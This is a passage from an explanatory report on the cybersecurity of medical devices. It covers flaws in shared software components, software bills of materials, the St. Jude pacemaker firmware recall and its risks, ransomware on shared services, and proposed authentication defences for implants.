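| Log4j, 2021 | Java library that records events | Hundreds of millions of devices | A CISA official | No total from the FDA |
| Axeda, 2022 | Program for servicing machines remotely | Over 150 models from over 100 companies | Forescout | No total, models listed as "potentially affected" |

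None of these components is an AI component, and the estimates measure different things.

Armis found the URGENT/11 flaws in VxWorks, an operating system made by Wind River. It estimated that they affected 200 million devices and that over two billion devices ran some version of VxWorks. Wind River's chief security architect, Arlen Baker, called the 200 million "not confirmed, nor do we believe it to be that high" (ADTmag, 2019), but gave no number of his own (iTnews, *Networking vulnerabilities leave 200m devices open to worm attacks*). Armis had a commercial reason to prefer a large number and Wind River a small one, and neither published a method that an outsider could check.

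The estimate may also have left devices out. IPnet's developer had licensed the software to others before Wind River bought the company in 2006. Armis later found IPnet in six more operating systems, according to SecurityWeek, and confirmed the flaws on BD's Alaris infusion pumps, which run one of them. HIPAA Journal lists affected products from BD, Dräger, GE Healthcare, Philips and Spacelabs. Armis (2019) described in a follow-up announcement how its researchers took over a Spacelabs bedside monitor at a security conference. This is good evidence that the flaws existed in medical equipment, but it does not help much in estimating how many machines were affected.

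**SweynTooth.** ASSET Group could count products because the Bluetooth industry keeps a public register that links certified chips to the products built on them. A search gave about 480 listings, each of which can cover several products. The group warned that not all of these products would be vulnerable, since much depends on how each product's own software handles Bluetooth messages. The researchers attacked five products, including a fitness band and a door lock, but no medical ones. Their list of possibly affected medical products included blood glucose meters from VivaCheck and pacemaker-related products from Medtronic. CISA's *SweynTooth Vulnerabilities* likewise says only that affected devices "may include" pacemakers and glucose monitors.

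**QNX.** The figure of 195 million includes vehicles with any version of QNX, but Verdict reports that the flaw was in versions from 2012 and earlier. Politico nevertheless wrote that the flaw had left 200 million cars vulnerable, according to ASIS International's *BlackBerry Finally Announces BadAlloc Vulnerability in QNX Devices*. This is equivalent to setting $c_i$ to 1 for every vehicle in the formula. Nobody published an equivalent number for medical devices, although CISA's *BadAlloc Vulnerability Affecting BlackBerry QNX RTOS* lists two affected versions of a QNX edition made specifically for them.

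Even fewer devices were exposed, because an attacker had to control the size of a program's memory request. A remote attacker also needed network access to a device with a vulnerable service "running and exposed", according to a BlackBerry statement quoted by SecurityWeek. A device could therefore contain the faulty function for its whole life without being exploitable.

**Log4j** is a free library that programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a vulnerable program by getting it to record specially written text, for example through an ordinary login form. Many affected internet servers were therefore exposed, and the FDA described active, widespread exploitation across industries. It said that Log4j was in medical devices and the systems that support them, and told manufacturers to check components they had bought as well as their own code. At the time, it knew of no confirmed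 harm involving a medical device.

**Axeda**, a program made by PTC, let manufacturers' technicians service machines remotely. Forescout found more than 2,000 machines running it on its customers' networks, about 54% of them in health care. This is a minimum, because most hospitals are not Forescout customers. Two-thirds of the affected types of medical device were imaging or laboratory machines. Axeda ran on Windows and Linux, and smaller medical devices usually have other operating systems, so its vulnerabilities probably have little direct relevance to prostheses or pumps.

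It was also unclear whether version 6.9.3 was affected. Forescout's technical report includes it, but a shorter Forescout article includes only earlier versions. A hospital with machines on 6.9.3 would therefore have counted them as exposed based on the report but not the article.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

On 30 January 2025 the FDA warned about two patient monitors used in hospitals and at home, the Contec CMS8000 and the Epsimed MN-120. The Epsimed monitor is a Contec monitor sold under another name, so the shared component was the entire device. A hospital that searched its inventory only for "Contec" would have missed any monitors listed under "Epsimed". The FDA's alert does not give the number of affected devices. No one has published a list of medical devices that contain MONAI, the imaging toolkit in which many flaws have been reported since September 2025.

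A shared service, like shared code, can affect many devices when it fails. In August 2026 a cyberattack on Boston Scientific, a large device manufacturer, disrupted its remote monitoring services. Two weeks later, on 8 September, the company announced that it had resolved the disruption, according to the news column beside the American Hospital Association's page *FDA warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in medical devices*. An inventory of the code inside each device would not have shown this risk, because the component they shared was the company's network.

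The Axeda program also depended on outside servers. In 2016 BD reported that the program on some older devices was still contacting an internet address whose registration had expired, and that malicious actors had since bought the address. Forescout said this was one reason its researchers later examined the program.

### The argument against monocultures

A monoculture is a population of devices that depend on the same component and so can fail together. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. Dan Geer and six other security specialists made the best-known argument against computing monocultures in 2003, about Microsoft's dominance of personal computers. Applied to medical devices, the argument is that devices with a common component fail together, that an attacker can reuse one exploit against all of them, and that manufacturers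 and owners repair them too slowly to prevent this.

Products that share a component contain different versions of it and use it differently. Only old versions of QNX had the memory flaw, and ASSET Group expected some products with vulnerable chips to be unaffected. Fewer devices are therefore exposed in the worst case than in the worked example, which treats a shared component as identical everywhere.

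Separate components are also less independent than the example assumes. The seven chip companies in the first SweynTooth announcement each had their own certified Bluetooth software, and all of it had flaws. ASSET Group traces some of these flaws to the Bluetooth specification, which did not define what a device should do if encryption starts during pairing, so each company decided for itself. A manufacturer that avoided VxWorks for variety could still have ended up with IPnet through one of the other six operating systems. If the flaws in any two of the ten separate components had a correlation of 0.2, the average would stay at 50,000, but the standard deviation would rise from 47,000 to about 79,000.

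Whether an exploit for one product works on others depends heavily on what the attacker wants to do. Crashing a device takes little knowledge of it, so a message that freezes one chip will probably freeze the same chip in other products. Taking control is harder. ASSET Group notes that an attacker would first need to learn how the firmware arranges its memory, which differs from product to product. Exploiting the QNX flaw similarly depended on each manufacturer's program, because the attacker needed a way to reach the faulty function.

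Axeda was easier to exploit repeatedly. Forescout found that its remote-control feature used the same password across a manufacturer's whole product line. Someone who bought one used machine and extracted the password could have used it on every similar machine they could reach. They would have needed a different password for another manufacturer's machines, but three of the seven flaws had severity scores above 9, and two of those required no password.

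Distance also limits how widely an attacker can reuse an exploit. An attacker could search the whole world for exposed Log4j servers in an afternoon, but a SweynTooth attacker had to be within radio range of each victim. Because many products used the flawed chips, the attacker might find more possible victims on a train, but could not attack every affected device at once. The monoculture argument is therefore much stronger for cloud services and hospital networks than for a prosthetic hand with only a short-range radio.

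There is strong evidence that vulnerable devices are repaired slowly, although the best numbers come from outside medicine. In December 2020, about 17 months after URGENT/11 was announced, Armis' *Unpatched, Unprepared, Unprotected* (2020) reported that 97% of affected industrial control devices still lacked the repair. Dark Reading's *Patching Still Poses Problems for Industrial Controllers, Networking Devices* (2020) adds that Armis used random sampling. Factories have their own reasons to put off updates, and Armis sells an alternative to updating, so 97% is not a good estimate for hospitals. Still, the true share would have to be much lower for slow repairs to be a minor problem.

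*Improving Vulnerability Management for Security-by-Design of Medical Devices* (Raso, Nanni et al., 2025) identifies small memories and the need to certify a device again after an update as obstacles to repairing medical devices. Repairs for SweynTooth had to go from the chip company to the device manufacturer and then to the owner, and they could be installed only if the manufacturer had built in a way to update the device. Dialog, one of the chip companies, had put the flawed code in memory that cannot be rewritten, so its engineers had to devise a workaround. CISA warned that repairing an operating system like QNX often means taking the device out of service, or even sending it away to have its memory chips replaced.

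Defenders of shared components reply that one repair serves every manufacturer that uses the component. Wind River fixed IPnet in VxWorks and notified its customers before the flaws became public, so the customers did not each have to find and fix the flaws themselves. With ten separate components, ten teams would have to do that work, and some might never find their flaws.

Sharing a component spares manufacturers the duplicated work of finding and fixing its flaws only while somebody maintains it. According to an FDA notice in Healthcare Purchasing News, the original vendor may no longer support IPnet, while some manufacturers still hold licences that let them use it without support. These manufacturers might have no central fix to pass on. Even when there is one, each manufacturer still has to get it into its own devices, which is the slowest part of the process.

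Another argument for common components is that rare ones get little testing. The 2008 defibrillator and the old Medtronic insulin pumps support this, since both carried out unauthenticated commands sent over their makers' own radio protocols. A popular Bluetooth library would at least have offered authentication, although manufacturers can leave it off, as WHILL did with its wheelchairs.

But wide use does not guarantee testing. Before URGENT/11, the public catalogue listed only 13 vulnerabilities for VxWorks in 32 years, despite its use in some two billion devices. Armis then found 11 in its networking code, some of which had been there for 13 years. The short record might reflect good engineering in the rest of the system, but it also suggests that few outsiders had examined the networking code. Using the 2% in the worked example therefore requires evidence that people test the component,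 such as a funded security team or published audits, and not just a count of the products that use it. Now that AI systems have made it easier to search for flaws, a long record with few reported vulnerabilities is even weaker evidence that a component is secure.

Nobody appears to have measured the yearly chance of a serious flaw in shared and separate components of medical devices, so choosing between them requires judgement. For a device that its owner can update at home, a well-maintained shared component is usually safer. An implant or prosthesis that stays on old firmware for years loses much of the benefit of pooled testing because fixes reach it late, so the number of devices using the same component matters more.

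### What a parts list can do

In the QNX and Axeda cases, the component company had to find out which manufacturers used its product. According to people who spoke to Politico, BlackBerry could not identify all of them. It reportedly wanted to inform its direct customers privately instead of making an announcement. PTC could notify only its active customers. Forescout's researchers assumed that former customers still had machines in use, so they compiled their own list and asked Health-ISAC to help pass on the warning. Publication came 210 days after the first report, more than twice the usual limit of 90. The journalist Kovacs reported that PTC knew of no attacks in the meantime.

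A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the software components in a product, which can be searched for a vulnerable component. It gives the supplier, name and version of each component and the other components inside it. For the example hand, it would list the radio software, the operating system, the model runtime and any smaller libraries that these contain. US law now requires manufacturers to give the FDA an SBOM for new devices that count as cyber devices.

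When a new CVE entry appears, a program compares its product name and version range with every SBOM on file. A match means that the product probably contains the flaw, so $c_i$ is 1. An engineer then checks whether the device uses the flawed function and whether an attacker could reach it. The manufacturer can publish a short statement that the product is or is not affected, so hospitals don't have to investigate every match themselves.

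An SBOM supplies only $c_i$, one of the three inputs in the formula. The number of units comes from sales records, and the reachable share comes from tests and settings. But BlackBerry and PTC lacked $c_i$, and a manufacturer with good SBOMs could find it in minutes.

### Where the matching fails

The comparison works only if both sides use the same name for a component. Developers install MONAI as a package called "monai", but the standard product identifier that vuln.today shows for one MONAI flaw uses "medical_open_network_for_ai", so a program that looks for an exact match finds nothing. The FDA's cybersecurity page links to two papers on such inconsistencies by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, from October 2024 and April 2026, so the problem has persisted despite several years of work on SBOMs.

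Comparing version numbers can cause the opposite error of counting safe devices as exposed. The open-source project Zephyr, for example, fixed its SweynTooth flaws in a new release and also added the fixes to older ones. A device with an older version number might therefore be safe.

Nested components are easy to miss in an SBOM. An infusion pump's SBOM could name its operating system but omit the IPnet code inside it, especially if the operating system company never supplied an SBOM. Code that an engineer copied into the firmware years ago may not appear at all. An SBOM for an AI-enabled device normally covers the software in the finished device, not the toolkit used to train the model. If someone used a MONAI flaw to alter a model during training, a search of the device's SBOM for MONAI would find nothing.

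Raso and colleagues write that engineers also have difficulty finding the information they need, because it is scattered across the CVE catalogue, CISA's medical advisories and scientific papers, in different formats. They propose a shared platform with a standard record for vulnerable medical devices. This would make searching easier, but somebody would still have to fill in the records.

Public dependency data cannot replace SBOMs. In December 2021, Google engineers counted more than 35,000 Java packages that depended on the vulnerable versions of Log4j, about 8% of the main public collection. Most depended on Log4j indirectly, through another package, so their developers might not have known. But the count covered only software published in that collection. Insulin pump firmware is closed, and its manufacturer doesn't upload a list of its components to a public collection. An SBOM given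 to a regulator isn't necessarily public either, and many devices now in use are older than the requirement to submit one. The Bluetooth register that ASSET Group searched is a useful exception, but it covers only radio chips, not the rest of the software.

### Strain on the vulnerability database

Even a perfect SBOM must be compared with a list of known vulnerabilities to show which devices are exposed. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, adds context to CVE entries, including the standard product names and severity scores that many matching programs rely on. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should redesign the database, with responses due by 13 October. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2026) summarises NIST's reasons: researchers using AI find far more flaws than before, AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack,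 and defenders have limited time and money. The newsletter also cites a report in The Record that NIST would limit its work on CVE entries because of the surge in reported flaws.

If NIST leaves the standard product name out of an entry in its vulnerability database, a program that searches by that name may find no match, just as it would for a device without the flaw. The manufacturer of the example hand might then leave a vulnerable Bluetooth library in place because its automatic check found nothing. It could reduce this risk by subscribing to warnings from each component's developers and repeating old searches whenever the database adds missing names. This is feasible for the few large components in the hand, but would be laborious for a product with hundreds of small ones.

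## From a security flaw to patient harm

A count of exposed devices measures how many people an attacker could reach, but not how many will be hurt. Before a published flaw leads to an injury, somebody has to write a working exploit, get access to a device and have a reason to attack it. The attack then has to do something that can hurt the wearer, and the safeguards of the device or the wearer have to fail. The table follows these steps for the example hand and the Bluetooth message that freezes its chip.

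| Step | In the example hand | Does the CVSS score cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | Somebody writes a message that freezes the chip | Partly: how difficult the attack is |
| Access | The attacker comes within radio range | Partly: the distance and whether a login is needed |
| Motive | The attacker wants this wearer's hand to freeze | No |
| Harmful effect | The hand freezes around a pan of boiling water | No |
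| Failed safeguards | The wearer cannot steady the pan with the other hand | No |

The score describes a component, so it does not cover an attacker's motive. The basic score also does not measure bodily harm, although version 4.0 lets users record a danger to human safety separately. Whoever scores a Bluetooth chip cannot know which products will contain it, so the score leaves out alarms, mechanical stops and any other safeguards for the wearer.

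Severity ratings do little to identify the patients in most danger. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, reviewed all 18 cybersecurity warnings that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. Menon rated 17 of them as high severity and the other as moderate to high, yet none of the flaws had led to a known injury. The high ratings are not surprising, because the FDA tends to warn about serious flaws. Despite the paper's title, the warnings were about weaknesses, not breaches.

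If the five steps were independent accidents, each with a hypothetical 1 in 10 chance, a wearer's risk would be 1 in 100,000. But somebody determined to hurt a particular wearer will look for an exploit, travel to get within range and wait for a dangerous moment. If that makes every step except the last nearly certain, this wearer's risk is about 1 in 10. Much of the disagreement about attacks on implants arises because some people are considering a typical wearer and others a targeted one.

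### What the record can show

In September 2026 the FDA still said it knew of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents in the cases it listed, and of no deliberate targeting of devices in clinical use. The latest case on the list, from January 2025, involves patient monitors, so the statement does not cover WHILL's wheelchairs. WHILL also knew of no victims.

An attack could be missing from this record for several reasons. The wearer or doctor may blame a more familiar cause, since people with diabetes have low glucose for many ordinary reasons and prosthesis wearers are used to a hand that malfunctions. An investigator may also find nothing unusual in the equipment. Menon describes a 2020 warning about GE Healthcare's monitoring stations, where an attack could have looked like normal network traffic. Patients and doctors who suspect an attack are not required to report it to the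 FDA.

Attacks on many people at once would be easier to notice, since clinics would see a sudden cluster of similar failures. The absence of known attacks is therefore good evidence that nobody has attacked implants on a large scale, but weaker evidence against an attack on one person, especially if it was disguised as a malfunction.

### The St. Jude pacemakers

The best-documented case involves heart implants made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott acquired in January 2017. In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec said publicly that attackers could crash the implants or change how they worked. They had not told the manufacturer or the FDA first. According to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*, the disclosure was part of a short-selling strategy, a bet that St. Jude's share price would fall.

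St. Jude rejected the claims and sued for defamation in a federal court in Minnesota, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Researchers at the University of Michigan also questioned the evidence for the crash, showing that a working implant gives the same error messages when it is not connected to a heart.

In January 2017, however, the FDA confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities. The weak point was Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that reads the implant by radio and sends the data to the clinic. Someone with an altered transmitter could change the implant's settings, drain its battery, or cause inappropriate pacing or shocks. Fornell (2017) observed that the FDA's warning seemed to contradict the company's response. Abbott later settled its case against Muddy Waters, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*. The firms were right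 about unauthorised access, but their evidence for the crash was weak. Their financial interest was a reason to check their claims, but not to dismiss them.

Abbott repaired the transmitters first, sending an update over the network in January 2017 that reached nearly all transmitters in use. Pacemakers needed new firmware, which the FDA approved that August. Any device that contacts a pacemaker with the new firmware must prove that it is authorised. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported 465,000 affected pacemakers in the United States. Abbott counted another 280,000 in other countries, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*.

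Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Meanwhile, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats a minute. The FDA published the malfunction rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. The last column applies those rates to all affected American pacemakers.

| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected number in 465,000 pacemakers |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
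| The pacemaker loses its current settings | 0.023% | About 110 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

The FDA and Abbott advised against surgery to replace the pacemakers. They asked doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit and to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker. For patients who could not do without it, doctors were to consider updating only where a temporary pacemaker was available.

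### Who chose the update

Many doctors thought the pacemaker update was a larger risk than hacking. In October 2017 the heart specialists at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell and at Hartford Hospital were not recommending it, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital put a patient's chance of being hacked at "one-in-a-billion". John Mandrola, a heart specialist in Louisville, discussed the update only with patients who asked. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA called the vulnerabilities an "unacceptable" risk and warned doctors not to dismiss hacking as too unlikely to matter, but the agency could not make patients accept the update.

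About a quarter of 10,854 patients in one study received the update, compared with 3.9% of 155 patients (about six people) in a Canadian study, according to Cardiovascular Business. Younger patients, men and people with newer implants were more likely to receive it. These figures reflect doctors' views as well as patients' choices, since patients could hardly choose an update their doctors never mentioned.

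As of 2017, no harmful attack had been recognised among 465,000 pacemakers. A common statistical rule puts the true rate of such attacks below about 3 in 465,000, or 1 in 155,000. The stated risk that the update would disable a pacemaker was 1 in 33,000, nearly five times as high, so the sceptical doctors had a reasonable case. But the calculation assumes that every harmful attack would have been recognised. If only one in five were, the two risks would be about equal. The calculation also uses only past data, while the update protects a patient for years after the flaw became public, when attackers may be better equipped.

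Later results were close to the forecast. *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* summarises a 2020 study in which nine of 220,500 pacemakers and eight of 196,800 defibrillators needed replacing because of the update. If those totals count only updated devices, the rate was about 1 in 24,500 for both types. In that study, 24% of active devices had the new firmware, and patients who depended on their pacemaker were less likely to have it. Both an attack and a failed update would be more dangerous for these patients.

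### Shocks from a security measure

Declining the update carried a risk that the doctors in 2017 did not discuss. Qian and colleagues describe a 56-year-old woman whose St. Jude defibrillator gave her a painful shock while she was sitting on her couch, and a second shock two hours later. Her bedside transmitter had the 2017 update, but her implant still had its old firmware.

The transmitter had connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The old firmware treats this pattern as a possible attack and switches the implant to a backup mode. In that mode, her defibrillator would deliver a shock if her heart rate exceeded 146 beats a minute, whereas her doctors had set it to start treatment at 160. She had an irregular heart rhythm that sometimes went above 150, so the implant probably misclassified it as a dangerous one. Nobody could confirm this because the backup mode does not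 store heart traces.

The same reset had occurred in 0.30% of about 83,000 defibrillators on the monitoring system, or roughly 250 devices. Most resets would not cause a shock, because the patient would also have to have a fast heartbeat at the wrong time. No device with the new firmware was known to have reset in this way. When the new firmware detects a possible attack, it turns off the implant's radio until a clinician has checked the device, but does not change the heart treatment.

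Qian and colleagues conclude that every eligible patient should have the update. One of them worked for Abbott, although they declared no conflict of interest, and a single case with an inferred cause cannot show how often such shocks happen. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022), the publisher's press release, calls it the first reported case. The case still changes the comparison that patients faced, because their situation could change even if they kept the old firmware. The clearest physical harm in the St. Jude affair came from a security measure and involved no attacker.

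### Harm through shared services

Criminals have disrupted medical care far more often by attacking ordinary computer systems than by attacking implants. Elekta makes radiotherapy machines and runs cloud services for the clinics that use them. In 2021 attackers hit those services with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities, according to *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026).

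A flaw can lead to patient harm much more easily in an attack like this. The attackers want money, so they do not need a grudge against any patient. They also do not need to understand radiotherapy or get near a machine, and one break-in reaches every clinic that uses the service. Delaying treatment is enough to cause harm. The usual safeguard of sending patients elsewhere works badly when many clinics lose the same service at once.

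The number of facilities affected does not show how many people were injured. Chase and colleagues describe the harm from cloud outages as indirect and latent. A few missed radiotherapy sessions may make a cancer slightly more likely to return years later, but nobody could trace one patient's relapse to the outage. Effects on crowding are easier to measure. Researchers found that after a 2021 ransomware attack on a San Diego hospital group, neighbouring emergency departments became busier and patients there waited longer. The FDA's statement that it knows of no injuries does not cover either attack, because neither is on its list.

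Surveys suggest that incidents affecting care are common, but their figures should be read with caution. TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* reports a survey by RunSafe Security, which sells software protection for devices. In March 2026, RunSafe used the online survey platform Pollfish to question 551 people involved in buying medical devices for health care organisations. Nearly a quarter said a cybersecurity incident had affected their devices, and 80% of those who had experienced an attack reported a moderate or significant effect on patient care.

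These effects ranged from manual workarounds to longer hospital stays, so the 80% includes a good deal of inconvenience. Several respondents may work for the same organisation, and RunSafe benefits if buyers are worried. Two results also seem inconsistent, as nearly 30% said they used devices whose support had ended, but 44% said they used such devices with known, unrepaired flaws. The 44% may be a share of that 30%, which would make it about 13% of all respondents. The survey is reasonable evidence that buyers are concerned, but it doesn't reliably show how many patients are harmed.

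### Is the attention to implants out of proportion?

Sceptics cite the lack of reported harm to patients. In 2018, Alexander and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada, whose article Cardiovascular Business summarises, pointed out that there had been no such reports even though hundreds of thousands of devices had flaws. The FDA's list supported the same point eight years later. Isolated attacks may have gone unnoticed, but that possibility cannot support a claim that there have been many, so defenders of implant security have to argue from what could happen.

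The sceptics also say that the attacks are difficult. Alexander and colleagues concluded that implants are hackable "only in specific cases of extremely narrow and difficult-to-reproduce circumstances". Mike Kijewski, who ran the device security company MedCrypt, told the Wall Street Journal that a pacemaker attacker would have to be close to the patient. His statement is more credible because he had a commercial reason to make the danger sound larger. The need to be nearby is a lasting obstacle, but the need for skill is less so, because AI systems now make it easier to find and exploit flaws, and people can reuse a working exploit that they could not have written.

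Nearly all patients are unlikely targets, because a thief can make more money from a hospital's records than from a pacemaker, and a violent person has simpler weapons. A few patients are at greater risk, such as politicians, witnesses in criminal trials and people with abusive partners. Doctors disabled the wireless functions of US Vice President Dick Cheney's heart implant in 2007 to prevent an attack. An attacker might choose this method partly because the death could look natural. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* assessed an attack using the St. Jude flaws as unlikely but potentially stealthy.

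Defenders of implant security stress that a rare attack could kill. Ordinary faults can kill too, so severity alone does not settle how much attention attacks deserve. Menon describes how some of the same St. Jude defibrillators had batteries that could drain suddenly and leave the patient without a life-saving shock. This danger was more likely than hacking. Abbott's April 2018 firmware release addressed both the battery fault and the security flaws.

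Sceptics fear that publicity about hacking will frighten patients away from devices that would help them, while defenders fear that one confirmed attack would damage public confidence. In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) tested how warnings affected 2,666 Americans recruited online. Participants imagined that they needed a pacemaker and chose between a connected model that offered better care and an unconnected one that offered better security. The researchers then told them about a newly discovered vulnerability.

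Trust in their doctor and the description of an attack as a physical danger influenced the participants' choices most. Few changed their minds after learning of the vulnerability, and a more detailed notice made them more confident in the device's security. This weakens the case for keeping quiet about flaws. But the participants were only imagining a heart condition and were told about a vulnerability, so the experiment cannot show how patients would react to a murder.

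The strongest reason to pay attention to implants is that people cannot take them off. A hospital can replace a faulty monitor, but a patient with a flawed pacemaker has to choose between living with the flaw, getting the update and having surgery. Waiting for the first victim before improving security would leave everyone who already has an implant with that choice. In the St. Jude case, a check on who was sending commands would have been one feature among many in a new design, but adding it afterwards meant a clinic visit for each of about 745,000 people, and most of those eligible did not get the update.

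The sceptics are therefore right about the average patient, who gains little from worrying about hackers and may lose something by refusing a useful device. They are also right that hospitals should protect their networks and shared services first. Their argument is weaker for manufacturers, which must make security decisions before anyone knows who will wear the device or who might want to hurt that person.

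## Engineering defences and their limits

The 2008 defibrillator carried out commands from any transmitter that used the right protocol. The obvious fix is for devices to check who is sending a command, which engineers have known how to do for decades. This is harder for implants than for prosthetic hands or wheelchairs, because implants have tiny batteries and because emergency clinicians who don't know the patient sometimes need access to the device to save the patient's life.

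### Proving who sent a command

A device can verify a sender without either side transmitting a password if both hold the same secret key. For example, an implant sends a random number to a clinic's programmer, which combines it with the key in a standard calculation and returns the result. The implant does the same calculation and checks that the results match. Recording the exchange doesn't help an attacker, because the implant picks a new number next time. The two sides can also use the key to encrypt the rest of the session, which keeps the data private and reveals any alteration.

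Requiring a programmer to authenticate with a secret key stops a stranger with a transmitter but not a thief with a stolen programmer. If every implant of a model uses the same key, anyone who extracts it from one programmer can command them all. Giving each implant its own key prevents this, but a clinic that has never seen the patient won't have the key. Public-key cryptography can avoid both problems, because the manufacturer signs a certificate for each programmer and the implant needs only the manufacturer's public key to check it. However, *e-SAFE* (2018), a proposed access scheme for implants, describes public-key methods as usually too demanding for such small devices. Most designs therefore rely on secret keys shared between programmer and implant.

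An attacker can drain an implant's battery by repeatedly triggering its public-key check, even if every attempt fails. Suppose the battery holds 10,000 joules and has to last ten years, which allows an average draw of about 32 microwatts. If each check takes 30 millijoules, one check a day uses about 1% of the battery's energy over ten years. One check every second would draw 30 milliwatts and empty the battery in less than four days.

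Halperin and colleagues proposed defences in which the implant authenticates a device requesting access using energy from that device's radio signal. Collecting the energy causes a delay. If the signal delivers one milliwatt, the implant needs 30 seconds to collect 30 millijoules. A shared-key check takes much less energy, so it would be quicker. *Towards Realistic Battery-DoS Protection of Implantable Medical Devices* (2019) warns that slow charging could block legitimate access in an emergency, and that a larger energy store adds both size and delay.

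### The emergency dilemma

An implant that blocks anyone without its key can also block emergency crews. If a patient with a heart implant collapses in a foreign city, the ambulance crew may need to read the implant or change its settings, but may not have the key. Today's Medical Developments (2011) pointed out that getting the key from the patient's usual clinic could cause a fatal delay.

An online service could confirm that a medical crew is authorized to access an implant. *POKs Based Secure and Energy-Efficient Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) proposes a hospital server that checks the programmer's identity, with a separate procedure for emergencies. *A Secure Proxy-based Access Control Scheme for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) argues that access should not depend on an online check, because it requires an internet connection. That argument is stronger now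 that ransomware has repeatedly taken hospital networks offline.

The simplest offline defence is to admit anyone who gets close enough. *Proximity-based Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* proposes that the implant measure the distance with ultrasound. A radio signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond, while sound in the body travels about 1.5 millimetres, so a modest clock can time sound, but not radio, precisely enough to measure short distances. According to Discover's *How to Prevent Heart Hackers From Turning Off Pacemakers*, a programmer further away would have to authenticate itself, but in an emergency the implant would admit anyone within a few inches. The researchers reported high accuracy in an emulated patient, which is good evidence that the measurement works but not that the whole scheme is secure.

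The rule assumes that patients will not let an attacker touch them. This is reasonable for a conscious adult in an empty street, but much less so on a packed train, during sleep, or in the home of an abusive partner. An attacker may also be able to seem close from a distance. A radio signal that induces a voltage in the ultrasound receiver could imitate a sound that arrives almost at once, much as interference imitated brain signals in the EEG experiments. *POKs Based Secure and Energy-Efficient Access Control* points out that existing touch-to-access schemes lack provable security.

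*Heart-to-Heart (H2H)* (Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar, 2013) proposed that the programmer and the implant create a key from the patient's heartbeat, which both record at the same moment, so nobody has to store or fetch the key. The time between beats varies slightly and unpredictably, so two devices that record the same variations must both be in contact with the patient. If each interval supplied four unpredictable bits, a 128-bit key would take 32 intervals, or nearly half a minute at 70 beats a minute.

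An attacker has to obtain the same timings. Cameras can estimate a person's pulse from small changes in skin colour, but timing each beat precisely enough is much harder. Older recordings would not help, because the intervals between beats keep changing. But the shape of a heartbeat stays similar over time, and Wu and colleagues describe successful attacks on systems that use this shape to identify people. In one attack, the researchers played a converted recording to the sensor from an ordinary audio player.

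The heartbeat is also least dependable in the emergencies when a crew most needs access. A pacemaker that sets a steady rhythm makes the intervals between beats easier to predict, and a heart in cardiac arrest has no regular beats to measure. The scheme would need another means of access for those patients, and an attacker would naturally try to exploit it.

*They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* (Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues, 2011) describes a prototype shield designed to be worn outside the patient's body. The shield jams unauthorised commands before the implant can receive them. It also jams the implant's transmissions, but it can still read them because it knows its own jamming signal and can subtract it. An authorised programmer communicates with the shield over an encrypted link, while an eavesdropper receives only noise. In an emergency, a crew can remove the shield to communicate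 with the implant directly.

In tests with second-hand defibrillators, the wearable device protected both the implant and its data. Its great advantage is that it works for people who already have a vulnerable implant, without surgery or new firmware. But it works only while the patient is wearing it and it is charged. Anyone who can take it off the patient can defeat it, and a much stronger transmitter could in principle overpower it.

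In a related design, the patient carries a device called the Cloaker, and the implant ignores unknown programmers while it detects the Cloaker's signal. If the signal disappears, the implant treats the situation as an emergency and accepts any programmer. *e-SAFE* cites an attack that exploits this rule by jamming the Cloaker, so that the implant accepts the attacker's programmer.

None of these answers distinguishes a paramedic from an attacker who can do whatever a paramedic does. A workable compromise is probably to limit what emergency access allows, since a crew usually needs only to read the implant or switch it to a simple, safe programme. The safe programme needs careful design too, because the St. Jude defibrillator gave unnecessary shocks in its backup mode. A log of every access would help investigators. *Synthesizing Stealthy Reprogramming Attacks on Cardiac Devices* (2018) also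 suggests a beep whenever something communicates with the implant, which is cheap but helps only a patient who is awake and can move away.

According to the same paper, manufacturers had adopted none of the protections that researchers had proposed. This seems too strong if it covers authentication in general, because Abbott's 2017 pacemaker firmware already required proof of authorisation. The dilemma also hardly applies to a prosthetic hand, which an ambulance crew can take off. Makers of prosthetic hands and wheelchairs therefore have little excuse for letting their devices accept unauthorised radio connections.

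### Updates, start-up and code on small batteries

Checking signed updates is practical even for an implant, because it installs them rarely. The device calculates a short fingerprint of the new software and uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the signature matches. This stops an attacker who can intercept an update but doesn't have the signing key. It would not stop a repeat of the SolarWinds attack, in which the company signed software that the attackers had already altered.

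A signature also stays valid on old software, so an attacker could install a genuine earlier version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the device should refuse versions below a minimum number. But that rule conflicts with the advice to let an implant return to its last working version if an update fails. One solution is to keep the previous version until the new one has run successfully for a while, and only then raise the minimum.

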